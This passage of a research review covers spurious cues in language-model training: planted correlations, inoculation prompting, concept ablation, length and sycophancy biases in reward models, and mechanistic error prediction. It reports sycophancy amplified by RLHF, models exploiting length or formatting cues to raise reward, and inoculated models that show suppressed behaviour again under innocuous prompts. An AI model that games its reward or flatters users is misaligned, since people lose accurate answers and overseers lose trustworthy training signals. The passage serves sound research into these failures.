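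Shaib and colleagues also looked for the same correlation in finished models, using tasks from FlanV2, a public collection of instructions built from fixed templates. On a tweet sentiment task with some words replaced by synonyms, OLMo-2-7B scored 85% with in-domain templates and 48% with cross-domain ones. GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%. But because the researchers didn't know which pairings of template and text each model had seen, they called a template in-domain for a text if the model had answered correctly with it, and cross-domain if the model had answered incorrectly. Any model sensitive to wording will do worse on close variants of prompts it has failed than on variants of prompts it answered correctly.

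The groups also seem to have been very small, because GPT-4o-mini's four in-domain scores on this task (100%, 50%, 25% and 88%) are all multiples of one eighth, after rounding. Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they could not confirm that either model was trained on FlanV2. They tested no reasoning models. They also report that sentence structure can affect whether a model refuses a request.

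### Three training methods

The syntax experiment used a perfect correlation and one training method. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues varied both. They tested nine patterns, planting each in 10% of the training examples and then in 90%. They used three training methods on Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, producing 162 fine-tuned models in total.

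*Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model to reproduce good answers. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one good and one bad, and raises the probability of the good one relative to the bad one. *Kahneman-Tversky optimisation* (KTO) also uses good and bad answers, but they don't have to be paired.

Some of the patterns added unnecessary text, such as a date that appeared only in the good answers. Others narrowed the range of answers. In one set of math problems, for instance, the affected answers were all between 1 and 5. The table shows the three models' average accuracy when the pattern was in 10% and in 90% of the examples.

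| Task and planted pattern | Supervised | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: solutions contain certain common words | 55% → 57% | 78% → 78% | 80% → 81% |
| Mathematics: answers lie between 1 and 5 | 54% → 64% | 79% → 78% | 80% → 75% |
| Questions on a passage: answers contain a date | 40% → 42% | 31% → 30% | 30% → 32% |
| Questions on a passage: answers come from late in the text | 44% → 32% | 31% → 30% | 30% → 29% |
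| Questions on a passage: the answer is always "no answer" | 47% → 11% | 31% → 28% | 31% → 20% |

The damage ranged from none to 36 points, and supervised training on the narrowed mathematics problems even worked better with more of the planted pattern. In two other tasks, writing sentences that ended in a given word, nearly every model failed at both levels, so those results are weak evidence about the cue.

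Supervised fine-tuning had the higher scores on most of the questions about a passage, but it also had by far the largest drops, while DPO started lower and its scores hardly changed. The drop is more relevant for anyone worried about a planted cue. Shuieh and colleagues mix up scores and drops when they conclude that preference-based methods are more robust in mathematics and supervised fine-tuning is stronger on passage questions.

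Even the drops are hard to compare, because supervised fine-tuning trained the models more heavily than DPO did. It made three passes through the data to DPO's one, with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) almost seven times as high. The DPO models may have been less affected by the cues only because training had changed them less. The study also had no version with the pattern in 0% of the examples, so it did not measure how much harm the first 10% did.

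A model can learn the cue without its score changing. One of the mathematics cues was the presence of "the", "number" or "in" in the solution. A model could learn to put "the" in every solution and still get the right answers. Such cues would matter more in a model that grades answers, for which the best-known cue is length.

### Which of two features a model learns

Whether a model learns a cue depends on more than the cue's frequency. If all the code in a training set is in Spanish and all the prose is in English, a classifier can separate the two perfectly either by language or by the presence of code. When researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on data like this and then gave it Spanish prose and English code, it sorted them by language.

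They ran the same contest for 663 pairs drawn from 37 features, including mood, formality, capital letters and whether the text made false claims. They then gave each feature one number, its *feature strength*, which works like a chess rating. If two features have strengths *s*₁ and *s*₂, the classifier's log-odds on the conflicting examples should favour the first by about *s*₁ − *s*₂. For example, strengths of 9 and 4 differ by 5, which gives odds of about 148 to 1. When a pair was left out of the estimation, the strengths predicted its winner 92% of the time. The ranking also carried over fairly well to four other models, with rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.92.

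Features that run through the whole text, like its language, were among the strongest. Lying, harmful advice and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) were among the weakest, although harmfulness was stronger in a 27-billion-parameter model. In one contest, the false training passages were also the emotional ones, and the classifier then classed a calm passage of absurd falsehoods about ocean tides with the true passages.

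A single number per feature can't explain all the results. The model learned mood when confident texts were happy and hesitant texts were sad, but it learned confidence when the pairing was reversed. When two features were about equally strong, about 40% of the training runs produced a classifier that gave the same answer for nearly every input.

Counterexamples helped, as they had with word overlap, and their number mattered more than their share of the data. Adding examples of a third combination, such as English code, and labelling them all by the weaker feature corrected the model on the fourth combination in 69% of pairs. It mostly failed when one feature was much stronger than the other. All of these results are preliminary, because AI agents carried out most of the experiments and the researcher who directed them thought it more likely than not that at least one of the conclusions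 was wrong.

### Confident errors about people who don't exist

*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether users can catch the wrong answers that planted cues cause by checking whether the model is unsure of them. The researchers studied *hallucinations*, which are plausible but made-up answers. They invented 20,000 people, each with a birthplace, university, employer and three other attributes. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined the attribute. Otherwise, the researchers drew it at random. They trained small models on half of these people and then asked about people the models had never encountered.

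The correlation makes it harder to identify made-up answers by their low confidence. Suppose there are 100 possible birthplaces. If ρ is 0, a model that knows nothing about a person can do no better than give each city a probability of 1%. A model that remembers the person might give the right city 99%, so low confidence is an excellent sign of a made-up answer. If ρ is 0.9, the surname alone justifies a probability of about 90%, so a guess can have almost the same confidence as a remembered answer.

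Wang and colleagues saw this pattern when they tested several detectors based on the model's probabilities, one based on its attention, and a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. All of them got worse as ρ rose. The same happened when the researchers took SmolLM2-1.7B, a model already trained on ordinary text, and trained it further on data about the invented people.

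In another version, the cue appeared only in the question-and-answer fine-tuning data, where questions about one attribute were tied to fixed wording. Without this correlation, a detector based on *perplexity* (how improbable the text is under the model) separated real from made-up answers almost perfectly, but its performance collapsed as the correlation grew stronger.

Training the models to reply "I don't know" about unfamiliar people did not solve the problem. As ρ rose, they more often answered when they should have refused, and they recalled fewer facts about people they had seen. Models with a billion parameters did no better than models with 100 million. This is only weak evidence against the argument from scale, because that argument is mainly about more varied text, and these models all learned from the same biographies.

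Wang and colleagues support the experiments with a theorem about kernel regression, a simpler model that predicts a label from the labels of similar training examples. The label is +1 for 99% of examples in one part of the input space, −1 for 99% in another part, and +1 or −1 with equal probability everywhere else. The average label in the first part is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. The model's confidence is the absolute value of its output, and a detector flags any output whose confidence is below a threshold.

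Under some technical conditions, a model can fit every training example exactly and still generalise well. According to the theorem, with enough data, such a model's confidence on new inputs approaches 0.98 in the two correlated regions and 0 elsewhere. Any threshold below 0.98 therefore accepts new inputs from the correlated regions. A model can avoid this by memorising each example and answering 0 to everything else. New inputs are then trivial to detect, but the model has learned nothing it can apply to them.

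Despite the theorem, the model's confident answers about new inputs are right 99% of the time in the correlated regions. The detector fails to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, which is different from failing to separate true answers from false ones. High confidence becomes misleading when the correlation breaks, for instance if the new people come from a country where surname has no link with birthplace. A confidence score computed from the old data can't be used to detect this change.

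Wang and colleagues also looked for the effect in existing models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. These models had no planted cue, so the researchers measured how often the things named in a question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. When the models were wrong, they were more confident and more consistent across repeated attempts if the overlap was higher. Asked which academic society had elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020, the model named the Association for Computing Machinery instead of the correct answer, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. By the paper's measure, the phrase "computer scientist" overlapped about eight times as much with the wrong society as with the right one. These results are suggestive, but overlap may correlate with other things that raise confidence, such as how famous the answer is.

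### Blocking a concept during training

If researchers know which cue is in the data, they can try to keep the model from learning it. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues proposed one way in 2025, called *concept ablation fine-tuning*. It relies on the finding that a concept often corresponds to a direction, or a few directions, among a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, describe the method as a projection. For a single direction *u* of length 1, it replaces the activations *h* with

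*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *u*)*u*,

which removes the part of *h* that lies along *u*. This happens both when the model computes an answer and when training works out how to adjust the weights. The model can't reduce its error by using the blocked concept, so training has to improve it in some other way. The projection applies only during fine-tuning. Afterwards the model runs as normal.

In a toy example, a restaurant review has activations of −2 for opinion and 3 for ambiance. Removing the ambiance direction leaves −2 and 0, so only the opinion can influence training. The opinion signal stays intact because the two directions are at right angles. At other angles, blocking the cue also blocks part of the feature the model should learn. If the angle is θ, a fraction sin θ of the opinion signal survives, which is 87% at 60 degrees and 50% at 30 degrees.

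*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) tests a related method on ClinicalBERT, a model for hospital notes. Blocking internal features related to artefacts of the notes during fine-tuning improved the model's predictions, while blocking the same number of features related to mortality made them worse. This comparison resembles the pair of edits used throughout this subject, but applied inside the model. It rules out the possibility that blocking any features at all would have helped. However, the cues occurred naturally, so nobody knew in advance how strong they were.

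### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

A stranger remedy needs no access to the model's internals. It adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the very behaviour the model should not learn, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. Wichers and colleagues, who ran the ambiance experiment mentioned earlier, and Tan and colleagues published it in October 2025 in separate papers, both called *Inoculation Prompting*.

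The test set in the ambiance experiment reversed the planted correlation. One of the added instructions told the model that reviews in the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews. The best instruction restored most of the accuracy lost to the planted correlation. Instructions that made the same claim about food or shoe size helped much less, so the benefit can't come merely from the test prompts differing from the training prompts.

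Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters, so the two features were perfectly correlated. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English and still often used capitals. When the training prompts included an instruction to use capitals instead, it later answered in Spanish with almost no capitals. The training answers were the same in both cases, and the researchers chose which habit to treat as the intended one.

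The usual explanation is that the instruction leaves the model less to learn. Training changes a model more when its answers differ more from the training examples. If the instruction already makes the model speak Spanish, the Spanish in the examples changes it little. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) calls this "explaining away" and measures it by how much the instruction raises the log-probability of a training answer before training. An answer whose probability rises from 10% to 80% scores log 8, or about 2.1.

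Wichers and colleagues turn the idea into a rough formula. Let *T*₀ be the strength of a behaviour before training, *T*ₛ its strength before training when the prompt includes the instruction, and *T*\* the strength that the training data reward. After training, and without the instruction, the behaviour has changed by

*k*(*T*\* − *T*ₛ),

where *k* is the share of the training effect that carries over to prompts without the instruction. Suppose a model's reliance on ambiance is 10 on a scale of 100, the data reward 90, and *k* is 1. Ordinary training raises reliance to 90. An instruction that already brings it to 80 leaves a gap of 10, so reliance ends at 20. A feeble instruction that brings it only to 30 leaves a gap of 60, and reliance ends at 70.

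The formula predicts that the best instructions are those that most strongly produce the unwanted behaviour in the untrained model. The correlation between how strongly an instruction produced the behaviour and how well it worked was 0.90 in the ambiance experiment and 0.57 to 0.69 in three others. Tan and colleagues found further support by first teaching a model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish. After that, "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation against Spanish. A similar attempt with Alice, who wrote in capitals, had a much weaker effect.

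The formula also explains one way the method fails. Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on answers that were both empathetic and playful, with prompts that asked for playfulness. The model did not become more playful, but it also learned little empathy, because asking for playful answers had already made them more empathetic. This problem did not arise when the training answers were playful and brief and the prompts asked for brevity. When Tan and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against Spanish, the model also used capitals less, for reasons they could not identify.

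Small changes in wording can strongly affect how well the method works. In one experiment, the training data taught a model to agree with users about mathematics. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" protected it from agreeing with wrong solutions, while "Respond as if the above solution is correct" was far less effective. The method is also unreliable for models that don't follow instructions well, and early results suggest that it weakens over longer training. But it didn't significantly harm performance on the main tasks when the training data contained no unwanted behaviour, which matters because most examples in real datasets are probably fine.

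The most worrying failure is that the suppressed behaviour may remain after inoculation. When prompted to use the cue, the inoculated model in the ambiance experiment relied on it more than an ordinarily trained model did. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that inoculated models can show the suppressed behaviour again under prompts that seem harmless. An evaluation that used only ordinary prompts would miss this. The model in the ambiance experiment may have learned to ignore the cue only when nothing in the prompt resembles the training instruction.

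Riché and colleagues compared both remedies with several others in nine experiments, in which the training data combined a wanted trait with an unwanted one. Concept ablation did worse than inoculation prompting on average, though the uncertainty was large. In three experiments where an instruction could not bring out the unwanted trait, for example because it was a cipher the model had not yet learned, inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods and concept ablation did slightly better.

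The researchers' own method replaces the instruction with an *inoculation adapter*, a small set of extra weights trained to produce the unwanted trait. They attach it during fine-tuning, keep it fixed, and remove it afterwards. The adapter worked in all three experiments where instructions had failed, and the researchers found no new hidden triggers from the simplest version. But that version kept less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting did.

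## Length and style in reward models

The cues planted in fine-tuning data affected a model's own answers. A cue can do more damage in a *reward model*, which grades answers so that developers can train another language model on the grades. To build one, developers collect human choices between two answers to the same prompt, then train a model to give each answer a score that predicts those choices. Under the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

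σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*t*)).

A lead of 1 point means a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 points means 88%. Developers then train the language model to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. Researchers call the whole process *reinforcement learning from human feedback*.

A reward model should score an answer by how good it is. Extra length, bullet points and agreement with the user are environmental features when adding them doesn't improve the answer. Length is a difficult case because longer answers are sometimes better.

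### Training on the scores shifts the data

The film classifier fails only if something outside it changes, such as the quality of the director's films. A reward model can fail without any outside change, because training on its scores alters the answers it has to grade. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how. If training reaches its exact optimum, the new probability of an answer *y* is proportional to

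*p*(*y*) × exp(β*r*(*y*)),

where *p*(*y*) is its original probability, *r*(*y*) is its score, and β is the strength of the training.

Suppose a language model endorses a user's false claim in 20% of its answers, and the reward model scores all of those answers exactly 1 point higher than the rest. Training multiplies the odds of endorsement by exp(β), so the share rises to 40% when β is 1 and to 83% when β is 3. Developers can get the same effect without training by sampling several answers and keeping the one with the highest score, a method called *best-of-N*. In this example, the best of 16 answers would endorse the claim 97% of the time.

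In general, a behaviour becomes more common if the answers that show it have a higher average value of exp(β*r*) than the answers that don't. When β is large, a few answers with extreme scores can dominate that average, even if the behaviour usually scores badly. The original rate also matters, because if a model never endorses the claim, training has no such answers to amplify.

The reward model is trained on people's choices between older answers, in which length or agreement with the user may have correlated with quality. A language model trained to score well on that reward model produces answers with more of whatever raised the score, and the correlation may not hold for these new answers.

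### Length in early reward models

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much this process depended on length. They trained reward models on three datasets and used each one to train a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. They then repeated the Llama training, replacing the reward model with a formula that gave higher scores to answers closer to a target length, regardless of content.

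| | Web questions | Technical questions | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer preferred in the data | 56% | 60% | 63% |
| Correlation between score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after training | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Win rate with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with the length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The win rates compare each trained model with the original, using OpenAI models as judges. The data favoured longer answers only slightly, but the scores followed length closely. The formula did about as well as the reward models.

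On the web questions, picking the longest of eight answers from the original model gave longer text than training on the formula did (141 tokens against 118), but it won only 48% of comparisons, which suggests that the judges weren't merely counting words. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the original model discourages repetitive padding, so the model has to lengthen its answers with more description.

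They also estimated that only 2% of the rise in score on the web questions came from anything other than length. This estimate compares answers of similar length from before and after training, and there were few of those because the average length had more than doubled. With a stronger penalty, which kept the answers shorter, the estimate was 15%.

Balancing the data, so that longer answers were preferred no more often than shorter ones, had mixed results. On the web questions, it removed the positive correlation, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. On dialogue, the correlation hardly changed. Balancing worked best on the technical questions, where the resulting language model wrote shorter answers than the original and still won 57% of comparisons with the model trained the standard way.

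### Formatting and length in newer reward models

RM-Bench, a 2025 benchmark, tests whether reward models score correct answers higher regardless of style. Each test starts with a better and a worse answer, both detailed and formatted in Markdown (a simple code for headings, lists and bold type). A language model then rewrites each answer as detailed plain text and as a short reply. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) used RM-Bench to test a 9-billion-parameter reward model before and after an attempt to remove its style bias.

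| Pairs | Ordinary training | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Easy: the better answer is longer or more formatted | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Normal: both have the same style | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Hard: the worse answer is longer or more formatted | 42.4% | 56.6% |

On the hard pairs, the ordinary reward model performed worse than chance. To correct this, the researchers estimated how each training pair affected errors on the easy and hard pairs, reweighted the training pairs accordingly, and retrained the model. Accuracy rose by 14.2 points on the hard pairs and fell by 14.0 on the easy ones. The new model apparently relied less on style but was no better at judging content. Accuracy also fell by 1.4 points on RewardBench 2, a benchmark the researchers had not used to choose the weights.

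A reward model can learn a formatting cue from very few examples. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes an experiment with planted cues. A bold answer beat an identical plain one in 0.7% of the training pairs, and an answer formatted as a list won in another 1.4%. The resulting reward model favoured bold text in 89.0% of comparisons and lists in 92.5%. These few pairs probably had a large effect because their answers differed only in formatting, so the model could learn nothing else from them.

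Efforts to remove length bias can also reverse it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics. Each model chose between an incorrect answer and a correct one. The correct answer was either concise (171 words on average) or wordy (477). An older model chose the correct answer more often when it was wordy. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to avoid a preference for long answers, chose it less often when it was wordy, sometimes preferring a short incorrect answer.

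### Agreement with the user

Fein and colleagues also tested whether a user's opinion affects the scores. For each reward model, they kept only the questions on which it already scored the right answer highest. They then added a right or wrong suggestion from the user.

| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong suggestion | Agreed with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (the older model) | 63% | 60% |
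| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

If suggestions had no effect, the columns would show 0% and 100%. The right suggestions are also a rough baseline, like the paraphrases of the medical questions. DeBERTa abandoned the right answer 40% of the time even when the user had suggested it, so its 63% may reflect general instability. The AllenAI model almost never went wrong after a right suggestion but followed 58% of the wrong ones. This is much clearer evidence that it relies on agreement.

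Shapira and colleagues argue that training can amplify such a bias but doesn't create it, so it must come from the learned reward, and ultimately from the choices people made. A language model's choices can contain the same bias. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a language model compared answers using written principles that explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but the reward model fitted to those choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight. Because this reward model scored a list of named behaviours, the researchers could see the weight and prevent it from being positive.

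### Rewriting an answer twice

Singhal and colleagues' correlations don't isolate the effect of length, since longer answers may also be more careful or more complete. Having a language model change an answer's length and comparing the two versions' scores doesn't isolate it either, because the rewrite changes other things too, as the gender edits did. For example, GPT-4o nearly always corrects typing errors, even when told to change nothing else.

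*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this by rewriting each answer twice. The language model shortens a long answer, then lengthens the shortened version. The estimated effect of length is the score of the second rewrite minus the score of the first. For a short answer, the model lengthens first and then shortens, and the estimate is again the long rewrite's score minus the short one's. Both versions have been through the rewriter, so any change it always makes cancels out.

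The scores in this example are invented. A reward model gives every answer 5 points, adds 0.5 if it is long, and subtracts 2 if it contains typing errors. The rewriter always corrects the errors.

| Original answer | Original score | Rewritten to the other length | Rewritten back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, no errors | 5.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Long, with errors | 3.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Short, with errors | 3.0 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
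| Short, with errors | 3.0 | 5.5 | 5.0 |

The naive estimate of the effect of length is 1.5, the difference between the average original scores of the long answers (4.5) and the short ones (3.0). Part of that difference comes from the short answers having more errors. The differences between each original and its first rewrite are 0.5, −1.5, 2.5 and 2.5, which average 1.0. This is still too high because the rewriter corrected more short answers than long ones. The difference between the two rewrites is 0.5 in every row, which is the true effect.

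Reber and colleagues ran a similar test on film reviews, measuring the effect of beginning with a vowel, which should have been zero. They added typing errors only to the reviews that began with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. It scored −5.6 after GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, and still −5.6 after GPT-4o restored the vowel. A single rewrite would suggest that the vowel lowered the score by 2 points, while the double rewrite correctly gives zero. As they added more errors, the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero, while the other two estimates moved further from it.

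The proof that the method works assumes that the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they add to the score independently of the attribute under study. The first assumption is doubtful for length. If the rewriter adds new facts whenever it lengthens an answer, the estimated effect of length will include the effect of those facts.

For several leading reward models of the time, the double-rewrite estimates of the effect of length were much smaller than the naive ones. Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive measurement. The RM-Bench results are evidence that this does not hold for all reward models, but they could also be partly an artefact of measurement. In two of the three kinds of hard pair, the better answer is a rewrite and the worse one is an original. If rewriting removed useful detail from the better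 answers, that would explain some of the low accuracy.

### When length is part of quality

A reward model that prefers longer answers may be responding to their quality rather than their length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses two tests to distinguish these explanations in language models that act as judges. One test adds filler to an answer, and the other compares a complete answer with a truncated one. A judge that responds only to length will prefer the longer text in both tests, while one that responds only to quality will prefer the complete answer but not the filler. Three of the five judges favoured the filler, though they also chose the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time. Claude slightly disfavoured the filler and chose the complete answer 96% of the time.

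Human judgements can also serve as a baseline. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used the double-rewrite method to make pairs of answers that differed in one feature, and asked three people to judge each pair. Models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did. Reward models disagreed with the human majority on about 15% of these pairs, but on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon and vagueness. By this standard, jargon and vagueness are much more serious problems than lists.

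At least part of the preference for length in automatic evaluations is a bias that people don't share. According to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), correcting the AlpacaEval benchmark for length raised its agreement with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98.

Researchers can avoid rewriting answers by using real pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer. *BiasReducer* (2026) selects 1,000 such pairs, in which the longer answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting. But a reward model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100% on this test, so the test can't detect overcorrection. Tests that edit environmental cues but not causal features have the same limitation.

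Some prompts also need longer answers than others, so the correlation between length and score should be measured among answers to the same prompt. Training and best-of-N both compare such answers. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, re-tested a published correction that cut the average correlation across all prompts from 0.32 to 0.04. Within single prompts, four newer reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before.

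### Training on both kinds of edit

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to remove the biases by adding training pairs in which the losing answer had extra jargon, vagueness or another unwanted feature. The reward model's disagreement with people fell by 17 points for jargon and 23 for vagueness, but rose from 13% to 17% for lists and from 41% to 44% for sycophancy. If a feature appears only in losing answers, a reward model learns to penalise it, when the aim is usually to make the model ignore it.

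Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, instead train on wins and ties. Their method, Crome, automates something like the human-written edits of film reviews:

1. A language model lists the attributes that determine the quality of an answer to a given question, such as accuracy and relevance.
2. It rewrites an answer to make one attribute better or worse. The better version wins the pair, which teaches the reward model to respond to that attribute.
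3. The researchers take two answers and attach them to an unrelated question. Neither is now any use, so the pair is a tie, which teaches the reward model to ignore the remaining differences.
4. They keep the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and train on these together with the original data.

If *d* is the difference between the two scores, the training penalty for a tie is

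−½[log σ(*d*) + log σ(−*d*)].

This is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2 points.

Researchers can make ties without knowing what the cues are, which is an advantage over ordinary environmental edits. But a reward model could learn to give all irrelevant answers the same score and still favour the longer of two relevant ones. Srivastava and colleagues also tried ties between paraphrases, and between answers rewritten to have the same content. Training with any of these kinds of tie worked better than training on the causal pairs alone. Ties using unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, while ties between answers with matched content gave the best results on reWordBench, which makes changes that preserve meaning.

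The table shows RewardBench accuracy for one version of the method, based on Gemma 2 9B. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs.

| Questions | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.9% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| Difficult chat | 63.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| Safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| Reasoning | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| Average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |

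Most of the gain came from safety and reasoning. Crome did worse than RRM on difficult chat in three of the six versions tested. With the Gemma model, it beat the other methods on 21 of the 23 kinds of change in reWordBench. But it remained sensitive to changes that should not matter, since its accuracy was 19.8% lower on reWordBench than on RewardBench, compared with 21.5% lower for RRM.

Srivastava and colleagues used the new reward models only for best-of-N selection. When each reward model picked from 32 answers, Crome's choice beat the ordinary reward model's in 45% of cases and lost in 22%, with GPT-4 as the judge. They did not train a language model on the scores, so the results don't show whether a model trained that way would learn to exploit new cues.

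### When removing one cue strengthens another

Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the scores of a recent reward model, minus a fixed penalty for every 100 tokens. With the largest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers, fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy.

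They interpret this as *reward bias substitution*: when training can no longer raise the score through length, it does so through another cue. Confidence is a plausible candidate, because phrases like "I'm not entirely sure" lengthen an answer and lower its reward. In Fein and colleagues' tests, adding that phrase to correct answers reduced the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. But the rise in the trained model's confidence was small compared with its loss of accuracy, and some of that loss may have come from cutting useful content.

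A benchmark of fixed answers can't detect this problem reliably, because the trained model will write different answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same correction to the same reward model can help when training starts from one language model and do harm when it starts from another, even though the benchmark results are identical. This holds even if the benchmark measures quality perfectly. They recommend training at least two different language models on the corrected scores, or using best-of-N with each, and then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in the new answers as well as correctness. None of the 30 published studies of bias correction they reviewed reported enough of these results to show that a bias was gone and had not been replaced by another.

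## Predicting out-of-distribution behaviour from a model's internal computation

Editing inputs reveals only the cues that a person or an automated search has proposed. If researchers knew what computation produces a model's right answers, they could check whether the model uses it on a new input. They might then predict an error without having anticipated the change that caused it.

Research on internal computation uses "causal" differently, to describe activations that affect the model's output, whether or not they encode the features that determine the correct answer. If a sentiment classifier relies on the director's name, the activations that encode the name are causal in this sense, although the name is an environmental feature. "Used" is a less confusing word for such activations.

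### Swapping activations between inputs

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on five tasks, mainly with Llama 3 8B Instruct. One task, PriceTag, asks whether an item's price lies between two bounds. The method starts from a hypothesis about how the model solves the task, called a *high-level causal model*. For PriceTag, earlier researchers had proposed that the model checks whether the price is above the lower bound (*P*) and whether it is below the upper bound (*Q*), and answers "yes" only if both are true.

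To find where the model stores the result of *P*, researchers run the model on two questions, copy some activations from one (the donor) into the other (the receiver), and let the model finish. If the copied activations hold the result of *P*, the model should answer the receiver question as the hypothesis predicts when *P* has the donor's value. These examples are invented.

| Receiver | Donor | Donor's value of *P* | Receiver's predicted answer |
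|---|---|---|---|
| Is $7 between $5 and $10? | Is $2 between $4 and $9? | False | Changes from "yes" to "no" |
| Is $7 between $5 and $10? | Is $15 between $12 and $20? | True | Stays "yes" |
| Is $3 between $5 and $10? | Is $15 between $12 and $20? | True | Changes from "no" to "yes" |

In the last row, "yes" is the wrong answer to the receiver's question, so the model should answer "yes" only if the copied activations encode the result of the check. If they encoded the donor's price instead, the model would compare $15 with the upper bound of $10 and answer "no".

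The result of a check may be spread over many neurons. Huang and colleagues therefore used *distributed alignment search*, which looks for a few directions among the activations. If Π is the projection onto those directions, the receiver's new activations are

*r*(new) = *r*(receiver) − Π*r*(receiver) + Π*r*(donor).

Unlike concept ablation, this method replaces the removed part with the donor's. The search adjusts the directions so that as many swaps as possible give the predicted answer. It used 10,000 pairs of ordinary questions that the model had answered correctly.

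### Two ways to predict an error

*Counterfactual simulation* uses these swaps to judge a new answer. Suppose a PriceTag question uses an unfamiliar currency symbol, and the model answers "yes".

1. If the answer came from the two checks, both must have been true.
2. Copy the activations for *P* from the new question into a dollar question that the model is known to answer correctly, such as the one about $3.
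3. See whether the receiver's answer is the one that a true *P* should produce, which is "yes" in this case.
4. Repeat with other receivers, and do the same for *Q*.
5. The share of swaps that give the expected answer is the score. A low score predicts that the model's answer to the new question is wrong.

*Value probing* takes less computation because it needs no swaps on the new question. A simple classifier, trained on ordinary questions, uses the located directions to predict whether a check is true or false. The score is the probability the classifier gives to the more likely value. A score of 0.97 suggests that the model completed the check clearly, while 0.55 suggests an unclear result and a probable error.

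Neither method needs examples of wrong answers for training. But both would probably miss an error in which the model clearly stores the wrong result, such as a confident "true" for a price below the lower bound. The swaps would then match the model's wrong answer.

### Scores before and after a shift

The other four tasks were naming the person who receives an object in a short story (IOI), naming a city's country (RAVEL), answering multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), and obeying an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books (UnlearnHP). Huang and colleagues tested two shifts per task, choosing ones that lowered the model's accuracy but kept the task the same.

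They compared their methods with two common baselines. One is the model's confidence, measured by the probabilities of its output tokens. The other is a linear probe trained to predict correctness from the activations at the last token of the prompt. The scores below are the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows one shift for each task.

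| Task and condition | Confidence | Last-token probe | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, ordinary | 0.793 | 0.955 | 0.907 | 0.888 |
| PriceTag, new currency symbol | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 | 0.777 |
| IOI, ordinary | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.999 | 0.804 |
| IOI, Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 | 0.611 |
| RAVEL, ordinary | 0.796 | 0.895 | 0.908 | 0.603 |
| RAVEL, different example cities | 0.693 | 0.858 | 0.931 | 0.652 |
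| MMLU, ordinary | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.785 | 0.798 |
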